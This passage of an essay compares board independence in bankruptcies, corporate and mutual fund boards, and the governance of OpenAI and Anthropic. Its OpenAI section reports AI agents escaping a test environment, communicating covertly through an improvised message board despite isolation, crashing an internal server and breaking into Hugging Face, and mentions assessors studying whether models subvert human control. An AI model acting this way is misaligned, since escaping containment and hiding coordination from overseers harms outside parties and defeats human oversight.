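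Payless had a financing agreement that required it to leave bankruptcy within 90 days, so delay hurt the creditors more than the owners. The creditors eventually accepted $21 million, or 6% of the dividends. Cremens's lawyers said he had seen himself as a mediator. The creditors had no reason to want a mediator the owners had chosen, especially one who also controlled their best claim.

The department store chain Neiman Marcus is a less clear case. In 2018, its owners moved MyTheresa, an online luxury business, out of the creditors' reach. In 2020, a month before the chain filed for bankruptcy, they appointed two directors to deal with the resulting claims, for $250,000 each plus $500 an hour. One of them, Marc Beilinson, couldn't answer the judge's questions about his investigation, and resigned. The other negotiated a settlement of about $172 million, and MyTheresa was soon worth $2.2 billion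 on the stock market.

The settlement looks terrible against that valuation, which nobody had at the time. The owners had already returned part of the business to creditors, and said that a sale process a year earlier had found no buyer willing to pay more than $500 million. The creditors' committee eventually agreed to the settlement, though it had little time to hold out for more.

These cases suggest that bankruptcy directors lower recoveries by settling claims against owners too cheaply, but the regression only weakly supports this. Ellias and colleagues found that creditors did no worse in cases where the director had investigated insiders than in other cases with a bankruptcy director. Companies may under-report investigations, or the directors may favour owners in other decisions, such as how to sell the business. Or the low recoveries may have little to do with the directors.

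### Auditioning for the next appointment

A bankruptcy director's seat lasts only months, so the potential loss from objecting (S in the inequality V > p × S) is mostly future appointments. Those come from a small group of private equity managers and law firms, who can see from public court records how well a director served the last owner. Ellias and colleagues call the result "auditioning bias".

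They identified 15 people who took these jobs repeatedly. The median person had held 13 directorships. Two law firms represented nearly half of the companies in the sample that had one of these 15 people on the board. Al Togut, a bankruptcy lawyer quoted by the American Bankruptcy Institute, described such directors as "grateful to the lawyers who brought them into the case."

These directors get most of their seats from a few clients, unlike the busy hedge fund directors who can lose one seat without much harm. A director who wins a large sum for creditors, who will never hire him, may annoy the people who might.

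Defenders of the practice argue that ordinary directors often know little about bankruptcy, and Selbst notes that Delaware courts expect boards facing complex deals to get expert help. Defenders also argue that a quick settlement may save a business and its jobs. But a board can hire advisers without putting them in charge of claims against the owner. The bankruptcies with these directors were also not significantly shorter, and creditors didn't file fewer objections in them.

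A better reply is that creditors' committees are biased too. Kenneth Rosen, a lawyer who advises companies in financial trouble, writes in *Distressed Firms Deserve Impartial, Transparent Investigations* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) that a committee that finds no misconduct risks a challenge to its fees, so it has a reason to find some. Ellias and his co-authors answer that judges are good at throwing out weak claims. Judges can do that more easily than revive a strong claim that a director has already settled.

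### Recent disputes over bankruptcy directors

Lawyers still disagree about whether these directors help. Slides from an October 2024 panel at ABI called the question "hotly contested" and repeated the 20% estimate.

The following spring, a court-appointed examiner criticised an independent director's investigation at Silvergate Capital, the parent of a failed bank. The director, Ivona Smith, had recommended releasing current and former executives from legal claims. Bloomberg Law's *Silvergate Capital Examiner Finds Board Investigation Deficient* (2025) reports that the examiner, Stephanie Wickouski, found gaps in the investigation and a conflict of interest, because Smith had used one of the company's own law firms. Smith had met the criteria for independence when she was appointed but, as with El Paso's conflicts committee, the problem came partly from the advisers.

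In *"Independence" Is a Misnomer*, Levitin (2025) thinks better procedures won't fix this. American rules on director independence are mainly meant to protect shareholders from managers, so they test for a director's ties to the company. In bankruptcy the creditors need protection from the shareholders, and a director can pass the usual tests while owing the job to the shareholder under investigation. An examiner like Wickouski doesn't depend on the owner for the next job, because a branch of the Justice Department chooses examiners. Levitin would have judges give independent directors no deference, while Ellias and his co-authors would have them defer to directors whom creditors overwhelmingly support.

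Selbst takes a middle position and would have courts look harder at how independent and thorough each investigation was. The Neiman Marcus judge did roughly this, but could question Beilinson only after the owners had appointed him and he had investigated. By then the deadline for leaving bankruptcy was approaching.

### Chief executives who help choose the board

Most large listed companies have no controlling owner, but their chief executives can influence who joins the board. *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members* (Shivdasani and Yermack, 1999) studies appointments at American companies in the mid-1990s. It compares companies where the chief executive sat on the nominating committee, or that had no such committee, with companies where a committee chose directors without the chief executive.

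Companies where the chief executive took part in choosing directors appointed fewer independent directors and more outsiders with conflicts of interest, such as business ties to the company. Share prices also reacted less favourably when these companies announced an independent director. In an earlier version of their paper, Shivdasani and Yermack also found that these companies' independent appointees were more likely to sit on many other boards.

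The share price result is more interesting because it compares directors who were all formally independent. Investors apparently valued a director less if the chief executive had helped choose them. But a share price reflects what investors expected on the day, and they may have been wrong. They may also have been reacting to other signs of a powerful chief executive, which the study can't separate from the effect of a bad selection process.

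The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq changed their rules after 2002 to reduce chief executives' direct role in nominating directors. Chief executives could still influence the choice informally, and shareholders almost always elect the company's nominees.

### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) uses a simpler measure that doesn't require knowing who sat on which committee. It counts directors as "co-opted" if they joined the board after the chief executive took office. Directors who were already there had usually helped hire the chief executive, to whom they owed nothing.

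Their sample covers about 1,500 large, medium and small American listed companies from 1996 to 2010. On the average board, 69% of directors were independent by the usual definition, but 47% were co-opted. The researchers examined how companies' treatment of their chief executives varied with the co-opted share, adjusting for the year, the company, its size and performance, and other features of the board.

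On an average board, a chief executive was more likely to lose the job when the company's shares had done badly. This link weakened by almost two-thirds when the proportion of co-opted directors rose by one standard deviation, which on a ten-person board means going from about five co-opted directors to about eight. On a fully co-opted board, the link almost disappeared. The same one-standard-deviation increase was associated with about 7% more pay for the chief executive, or roughly $345,000 a year, and there was no sign that the extra pay depended more on results.

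Investment in buildings and equipment rose too, by about 3% of its average level. This is weaker evidence of poor oversight, because more investment may be good for shareholders. The increase also disappeared when the researchers compared companies within an industry instead of following each company over time.

The ordinary measure of board independence explained little of this. Independent directors who joined after the chief executive behaved much like other co-opted directors, while those who joined before were associated with more dismissals of chief executives for poor performance and with lower chief executive pay. If that's right, it helps explain why so many studies that grouped the two together have found no clear benefit from independent boards.

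The measure is crude, however, because it counts any director who joined after the chief executive as co-opted, even one nominated by a big investor. Companies also often describe dismissals as retirements, so the researchers had to guess which chief executives were dismissed, and they counted any departure before the age of 60 as forced. Only about 2.5% of chief executives left this way in a given year, so the dismissal result is based on relatively few cases.

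Later researchers have used the same measure to study other decisions. *Not clawing the hand that feeds you* links co-opted boards with fewer clawbacks, which let a company recover pay from executives. The study also shows a stronger link where a co-opted director sits on the pay committee. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (2025) connects co-opted directors with rules that protect managers' jobs by making a company harder to take over.

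*The bright side of co-opted boards*, however, links such boards to more innovation, apparently because a chief executive who is less afraid of dismissal can take risks that may not bring returns for years. Weak oversight could therefore help shareholders in some companies and hurt them in others, and we can't tell which from the dismissal and pay results alone.

### Why a successful chief executive may get a weaker board

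*Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach, 1998) describes a model in which the board doesn't know how able the chief executive is and learns from the company's results. The board can investigate further and, if the news is bad, hire a replacement of average ability. The chief executive dislikes being investigated and bargains with the directors over pay and who joins the board.

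A simplified version shows why good results help the chief executive in this bargain. Let a be the board's current estimate of what the chief executive is worth to the company, and r the expected worth of a replacement. After investigating, the board will have a new estimate, m. It keeps the chief executive if m is above r and otherwise hires the replacement. The gain from investigating, before its cost, is therefore

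E[max(m, r)] − max(a, r)

where E means the average over the possible results. Suppose a replacement is worth $100 million, and an investigation is equally likely to raise or lower the estimate by $30 million. The table gives the outcome for three chief executives, in millions of dollars.

| Current estimate | After good news | After bad news | Average outcome if the board investigates | Gain from investigating |
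|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 140 | 80, so the board hires a replacement worth 100 | 120 | 10 |
| 120 | 150 | 90, so the board hires a replacement worth 100 | 125 | 5 |
| 140 | 170 | 110, so the chief executive stays | 140 | 0 |

The board has good reason to investigate the chief executive worth $110 million, but not the one worth $140 million, whom it would keep whatever it found. If the more valuable executive asks for friendlier directors and might otherwise leave or demand more money, the board can agree at little cost to shareholders. Hermalin and Weisbach represent a director's lack of independence as a distaste for monitoring, so "friendlier" here means less willing to investigate.

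The model makes the results on co-opted boards hard to interpret. Successful chief executives earn more and keep their jobs long enough for new directors to arrive. A long record also means that one bad year barely changes the board's opinion of them. Their companies would therefore have co-opted boards, high pay and few dismissals after bad years even if the directors were doing exactly what shareholders wanted.

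Independent directors can also look worse than they are. Hermalin and Weisbach found in 1988 that companies tended to add outside directors after doing badly. A simple comparison would make outside directors seem linked to poor results, even though the poor results came first.

Coles and colleagues tried to deal with this in two ways. They removed the part of co-option that a chief executive's time in office could explain, and most of the results held. They also used the stock exchanges' 2002 rules, which required companies to have a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short mostly added new independent directors, who counted as co-opted because the chief executive was already in office. Co-option therefore rose for a reason unrelated to the chief executive's ability.

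The main results largely held up in this test too. This is the study's best evidence that co-option itself weakens oversight, but it isn't conclusive. The affected companies had resisted independent boards until then, and many other rules on accounting and board committees changed at the same time. The researchers allowed for a separate effect of these reforms, but they had to make assumptions about how the reforms worked.

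The bargaining explanation fits the bankruptcy directors less well. Sycamore didn't need good results to get a friendlier board at Nine West, because an owner with all the votes can appoint whomever it likes, even after its company has failed. Cause and effect are hard to separate in the bankruptcy cases because companies that use these directors may already differ from those that don't, and a model of successful chief executives does little to solve that problem.

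### Mutual funds and the yearly vote

American mutual funds are a closer match to private funds. A manager sets up each fund, chooses the first directors and runs the investments for a fee. But mutual funds are open to the public, and their boards can end the manager's contract by not renewing it, a power that few private fund investors have. Under the Investment Company Act of 1940, the contract lapses after the first two years unless the fund renews it every year with the votes of a majority of its independent directors.

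If a mutual fund's independent directors do nothing, the manager loses its contract, whereas in a typical private fund, investors who don't reply to a vote help keep the general partner in place. The independent directors can also end the contract early, without penalty, on no more than 60 days' notice. The manager must give them the information they reasonably need to judge the contract's terms.

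The Act requires at least 40% of a fund's directors to be independent. In 2001 the SEC adopted rules that required an independent majority at any fund relying on certain common exemptions, and left the choice of new independent directors to the existing ones. So the manager picks the first board, but after that the independent directors at most funds largely choose their own successors.

In 2003 New York's attorney general exposed managers who had let favoured clients trade in and out of funds at other investors' expense. The SEC responded in 2004 by voting three to two for a rule that would have required funds using the exemptions to have an independent chair and 75% independent directors. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, sued.

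A federal appeals court ruled in 2005 that the SEC had the power to make such a rule, unlike its later rules for private funds. But the court found that the agency hadn't properly considered the costs, or the cheaper option of making funds tell investors whether their chair was independent. The SEC adopted the rule again eight days later. In 2006 the court struck down both requirements because the SEC had relied on cost figures that the public had no chance to comment on. The agency asked for more comments but never reinstated the requirements.

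The court didn't decide whether independent chairs help investors. Most fund groups later moved to boards that were at least three-quarters independent anyway, which makes it harder to find comparable funds with less independent boards.

### Fees, mergers and scandals

Peter Tufano and Matthew Sevick (1997), in *Board Structure and Fee-Setting in the U.S. Mutual Fund Industry*, compared fees across funds in the early 1990s. Fees were lower at funds whose boards were smaller and had a larger share of independent directors. They also found some evidence that better-paid independent directors approved higher fees. Because the study compares different funds at one time, it can't rule out that managers who wanted to charge less chose more independent boards.

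In *Board Structure, Mergers, and Shareholder Welfare* (2007), Ajay Khorana, Tufano and Lei Wedge studied fund mergers between 1999 and 2001 and found a clearer benefit. Merging a badly performing fund into another manager's fund often helped its investors, but its directors could lose their seats. Boards with more independent directors tolerated less underperformance before agreeing to a merger. The effect was strongest when every director was independent, a higher share than the SEC's 75%.

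Directors with more pay to lose were less likely to approve such a merger. Here, p in the inequality is close to one even if nobody retaliates, because the board disappears with the fund. A rule that stops the manager from removing directors therefore wouldn't help. The study has the usual weakness that managers willing to give up a failing fund may also be more willing to accept independent boards.

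Other researchers found no benefit. In *Do Independent Directors and Chairmen Matter?* (2007), Stephen Ferris and Xuemin Yan reported that neither the board's independence nor the chair's was related to a fund group's involvement in the scandals or to overall performance. The SEC's economists had warned in 2006 that fund returns vary so much that studies could easily miss a real benefit from an independent chair. Fees are steadier than returns, so a study of fees has a better chance of detecting a benefit.

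All of these studies also compare funds that already have independent directors, as the law requires. They can show whether a board with 80% independent directors does better than one with 60%, but not what would happen if the manager controlled every seat, as it does in many private funds.

Camelia Kuhnen (2009), in *Business Networks, Corporate Governance, and Contracting in the Mutual Fund Industry*, found that directors and managers who had worked together before tended to hire each other again, much as the bankruptcy directors and their law firms do. But she found no evidence that investors did better or worse as a result. Directors who already know a manager might be more willing to do the manager a favour, but also better informed about whom they are hiring. On this evidence, repeat business alone doesn't show that a board is failing.

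### Why mutual fund boards rarely dismiss the manager

Fund directors almost always renew the manager's contract. Warren Buffett complained in his 2002 letter to Berkshire Hathaway's shareholders that boards at thousands of funds had rehired the same manager year after year, however badly the manager had performed.

Fund directors do negotiate over fees. Jerold Warner and Joanna Wu (2011) found in *Why Do Mutual Fund Advisory Contracts Change?* that when managers' fee rates changed, they typically moved by more than a quarter, in either direction. Rates fell mainly as funds grew and became cheaper to run per dollar, and they didn't fall after very poor performance. So directors may use the yearly review to get investors a share of the savings from size, but they don't seem to use it to punish managers for poor performance.

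Money explains some of this. The same directors often oversee all or most of a manager's funds. A director who earns $250,000 a year for overseeing 80 funds earns about $3,000 for each, but a quarrel over one fund could make the whole job unpleasant. Yet the manager can't easily remove these directors, and the other independent directors choose their successors. If p is really that low, fear of losing the seat can't be the whole explanation.

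Replacing the manager is also difficult. A mutual fund usually has no staff, so the manager supplies its office, its records and often its officers. The fund's investors must approve a contract with a new manager, which means paying to hold a vote. Investors can take their money out on any business day, so a director may reasonably think that those who dislike the manager have already left.

Courts haven't pushed boards to be tougher. Investors can sue a manager over excessive fees, but in *Jones v. Harris Associates* (2010) the Supreme Court required them to show that the fee was so large it bore no reasonable relationship to the services and could not have come from arm's-length bargaining. The court also told judges to give considerable weight to independent directors' approval of a fee when the directors were well informed and followed a careful process.

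In 1997, the independent trustees of a fund run by Louis Navellier, a well-known stock picker, refused to renew his firm's contract and brought in another firm. They were using a power that the law expressly gave them. The fund's investors voted against the replacement, the trustees resigned, and Navellier's firm returned. It then sued the trustees, who won only after a jury trial. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict in 2001.

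## OpenAI: a nonprofit board above the company

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, lost a fight similar to the one Navellier's trustees lost to investors. OpenAI's employees and investors won even though, unlike Navellier's investors, they had no vote.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, benefits all of humanity. It created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, and the nonprofit's board controlled that subsidiary. Sitting board members chose new directors, and investors couldn't remove any director. Microsoft, the largest investor, had committed about $13 billion without getting a board seat.

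### The dismissal of Sam Altman

By November 2023 the board was down to six directors, because three had left that year and the board hadn't replaced them. Three of the six worked at OpenAI: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner came from outside. Four votes made a majority. On November 17 Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, explaining only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Toner gave examples in an interview the following year, saying for instance that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter.

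In terms of the inequality V > p × S, these directors had little to lose, because nobody could take away their seats and the three outsiders owned no shares in the company. A board that Altman or Microsoft could have replaced would probably not have tried to dismiss Altman, so the dismissal is some evidence that independent appointment changes what a board is willing to do.

Altman's dismissal lasted five days. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Sutskever, who by then regretted his vote, signed it too. Money was one motive, because employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Many also trusted Altman, and the board had given them no good reason for dismissing him.

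According to the employees' letter, the directors had told OpenAI's managers that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. That might be true if the work was dangerous and destroying the company would stop it. But under Microsoft's offer, mostly the same people would have continued the same work at a company with no nonprofit above it, while the board kept control of an organisation with about 70 employees. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* warns about this kind of pressure from employees and suppliers, and changing who appoints the directors does not reduce it. The episode also supports the worry that independent guardians do too much, since four people nearly emptied a large company with almost no warning to its staff or its main investor.

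### Who chose the next board

The departing directors and Altman's side negotiated over the replacements and settled on Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, only D'Angelo stayed. Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat and accepted an outside investigation. He had a say in who would oversee him, but not a free choice, because D'Angelo remained on the board.

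Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation, which the law firm WilmerHale carried out. OpenAI's summary, published in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale thought the old directors had acted within their discretion but had moved too fast and given Altman no chance to respond, and it found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". When OpenAI released the summary, the board also gave Altman his seat back and added three outsiders.

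OpenAI never published the full report, and the directors who oversaw the review were people Altman had accepted, much as owners choose the bankruptcy directors who investigate them. But the review found that the old board had stayed within its powers, which did not help Altman and is some evidence that the review was honest. If the review is right about the old board's motives, that board was willing to confront a chief executive, but this is weak evidence that it would have stopped a dangerous product.

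### The Safety and Security Committee

The new board created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, shortly after Sutskever and another leader of OpenAI's long-term safety research had resigned. Its members were Taylor, D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman (a former general counsel of Sony) and Altman, so the chief executive was helping to judge his own company's safety practices. The committee had 90 days to review those practices and give the full board its recommended changes.

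In September 2024 Altman left the committee, and the board made it a permanent oversight body that could delay releases. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who had joined the board a month earlier, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency. Altman's departure removed the most obvious conflict of interest, although he kept his vote on the board that appoints the committee's members.

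### What the attorneys general required

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to free the company from the nonprofit's control. A nonprofit has no shareholders to object, but state attorneys general can act for the people it is supposed to benefit. OpenAI's intended beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and both secured conditions before agreeing not to oppose the version that took effect on October 28, 2025.

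The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the company is a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that at that date the Foundation owned 26% of the company (worth about $130 billion), Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and employees and other investors owned 47%. The Foundation's control comes from a separate class of stock, Class N, which carries the power to appoint directors, and doesn't depend on its 26% stake. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the Foundation's board can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell itself and, in most cases, to create new shares that vote on directors.

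The memorandum gives the Foundation the exclusive power to appoint directors, but its power to remove them is not exclusive. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), an analysis by campaigners who opposed the restructuring. At the October 2025 stakes, if the Foundation voted against a removal, the other shareholders would need about 90% of their own votes (66.7 out of 74), so they couldn't succeed without Microsoft. Replacing the whole board would take them at least two years, and the Foundation would choose every new director. The shareholders' removal power is therefore weak for now, but it would get stronger if new share issues shrank the Foundation's stake.

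The Foundation's own board could also give up its Class N stock. California's attorney general gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or to weaker rights for that stock, so the attorney general has time to go to court but can't veto the decision. This question may come up soon, because OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner.

The conditions also give the Foundation powers over safety beyond its appointment rights. OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the Foundation, and a contract is supposed to give it an approval right over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair can't be a director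 of the company but can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same regular information as the directors.

An investors' advisory committee at a private fund has nothing like these powers. The arrangement also partly makes up for the public's lack of a vote. In an ordinary public benefit corporation, only sizeable shareholders can sue over the mission, but here an elected official can take the Foundation to court. OpenAI also can't end the memorandum without California's consent. But OpenAI hasn't published the contract or explained what it counts as "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell which decisions need the committee's approval.

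### Two boards with mostly the same members

At the restructuring, all of the Foundation's nine directors except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI says the overlap is meant to make sure the mission and commercial success advance together, and "to avoid fragmented governance".

Critics reply that one group of people is overseeing itself. The Foundation can dismiss the company's directors, but most of the people making that decision would be dismissing themselves or their colleagues. Not For Private Gain expresses doubt that even well-informed directors acting in good faith could consistently keep the two roles apart. The consumer advocate Robert Weissman, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the Foundation's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the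 Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman.

Weissman's argument is slightly overstated, given that the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023. OpenAI's reasoning also has some merit. Directors who sit in the company's meetings hear about its plans early, and a board can't oversee much if it learns about a major product from Twitter. Two separate boards might also disagree in an emergency, when delay is harmful. But Kolter gets the information as an observer, without taking on a second set of duties. The Foundation could give all its directors that status and appoint other people to run the company, so the need for information doesn't justify such a large overlap.

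The membership has changed since then. Summers left in November 2025. In July 2026 David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the bank BNY, joined both boards. In September the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the safety committee, but would only be an observer on OpenAI Group's board. If nobody else has left, the Foundation now has eleven directors, nine of whom sit on both boards.

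Both states gave the Foundation a year from the restructuring to have a second director who isn't on the company's board. Christiano's appointment seems to satisfy Delaware, which required two such directors, including the committee's chair. California's memorandum requires "at least one current NFP director", besides the chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Taken literally, this means someone who was already a director in October 2025 has to leave the company's board, though Bonta may well accept a newcomer.

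Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on testing AI models for the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Directors who only wanted a loyal colleague would have been unlikely to pick him. But they picked him while OpenAI was under heavy criticism for a security incident, and he has one vote on a committee where most of the other members probably sit on both boards.

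Coles, Daniel and Naveen count directors as co-opted if they joined the board after the chief executive took office. By that measure, nine of the ten directors other than Altman are co-opted, because he became chief executive in 2019 and only D'Angelo was on the board before then. The measure also counts Christiano as co-opted, so it is a poor guide to how any one director will behave.

Business ties may matter more than when someone joined. In a review of the first ten months, Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The memorandum requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, but it lets that same board decide who qualifies.

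The Foundation also has money at stake. If delaying a model cut the company's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose $1.3 billion at the October 2025 valuation. It would get additional shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warns that this could make it favour speed. Unlike a charitable trust that holds a general partner's share, the Foundation stands to gain a great deal, though from the company's growth rather than its caution. The mission-only rule bars directors from weighing shareholders' gains in safety decisions, but outsiders cannot check whether they comply.

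### How the committee has used its powers

The Safety and Security Committee has delayed releases. In May 2026 Kolter testified in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change of structure. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He also said nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain.

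That is a better record than the El Paso committee's, which approved every dropdown from 2008 to 2010. But Kolter was defending his own committee's work, and the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or for how long. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI accepts the committee's authority, or that the delays were too short for anyone to object.

OpenAI's most serious known safety failure happened before any release, in July 2026, when its AI agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. There had been warnings. According to Not For Private Gain, agents that should have been isolated from each other had been using an improvised message board since May. On June 27 OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server,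 and three days later the company resumed its cyber evaluations.

The committee's mandate covers how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, so the committee could have demanded a pause if it had known. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether anyone told the committee. It may never have received a document like the crucial one that the Weavering directors had but didn't read.

It may also lack the staff to investigate. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. When a lawyer at the Musk trial asked Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he answered that the company is the part that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". This answer doesn't prove neglect, because a committee can oversee research without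 doing it. The campaigners tend to assume the worst when information is missing, but OpenAI could settle this doubt by publishing how many oversight staff the Foundation has.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

A part-time committee without its own staff depends on employees to report problems. By October 1, 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The company later called this a "breach of trust" and denied that it had dismissed them over safety concerns or for speaking out. Chan (2026) notes in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company gave few specifics.

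The three responded in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking to the press and describe what each of them had done:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He says that he tried to follow company policies, which were still changing during the investigation.
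- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says that she asked for the access to be removed when she no longer needed it, that the IT department failed to do so, and that she reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive email by accident.

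Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. A company with valuable secrets needs confidentiality rules, and it may have evidence that it can't publish. But even justified dismissals can discourage other employees, especially when the rule is unclear. In the inequality, an employee considering raising a problem with an outsider now has reason to think p is higher, and S includes a salary and possibly a large shareholding. The letter asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations. Clear rules would lower p for people who follow them, with little loss of secrecy for the company.

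The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to limit outside auditors. On September 12, Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after OpenAI's rival Anthropic made a similar pledge.

### The embedded assessors

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, whose staff would work inside the company. The table draws on the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and on OpenAI's descriptions quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

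| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, without payment |
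| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers and will publish some findings |

OpenAI chose all four and agreed on the scope of each assessment. Transluce can send only staff OpenAI approves, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

OpenAI also has some control over what the public learns. It sees Transluce's report before release and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the agents that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased model. Apollo's terms allow redactions of confidential information, but not of findings merely because they are unfavourable. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also allows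 the company to request delays in publication. A delay can be reasonable if a report describes a flaw that attackers could use before OpenAI fixes it. But if OpenAI released a model in January and a critical report was delayed until March, customers would use the model for two months without the warning.

Both Apollo and Transluce may explain publicly how the restrictions affected their conclusions. More importantly for the board, Transluce will give the Safety and Security Committee its complete, unredacted findings and can also bring it disputes about access or redactions. The committee will therefore get some information that management hasn't edited, even if management decided what Transluce could examine. Unlike the bank that advised the El Paso committee, Transluce has no fee that depends on its conclusions. But it hopes for a larger assessment in early 2027, the details of which aren't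 final.

Conversations with employees are more restricted. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

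OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it falls well short of Altman's promise. The rule about unapproved employees looks like the programme's weakest part. It may protect trade secrets, but an employee who is worried about a model and remembers what happened in October is unlikely to raise the concern with an assessor who has to tell OpenAI first.

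## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to keep the two roles apart. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects a majority of the company's directors, and the trustees should have no financial stake in the company. But when Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, it also made its founders controlling shareholders by giving them just over half of the ordinary shareholder vote.

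### The original design

Anthropic announced the trust in 2023. The company reasoned that AI could greatly harm or benefit people who have no contract with it and no way to bargain over these effects. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, but only shareholders could elect, remove or sue its directors. It therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", with a duty to consider both profit and the public.

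The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, whose main use is to elect and remove directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* how this worked at first. Class T elected one of the company's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years.

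Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviews. Since then, the sitting trustees have elected their own successors. They have to consult the company's directors and chief executive about new trustees but don't need their consent. Trustees serve one-year terms so that they regularly reassess each other. A trustee who annoys the company's executives therefore keeps the seat as long as the other trustees approve.

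The trustees can ask the company for any information they reasonably need. It may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. It must also warn them before certain major actions. These include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong.

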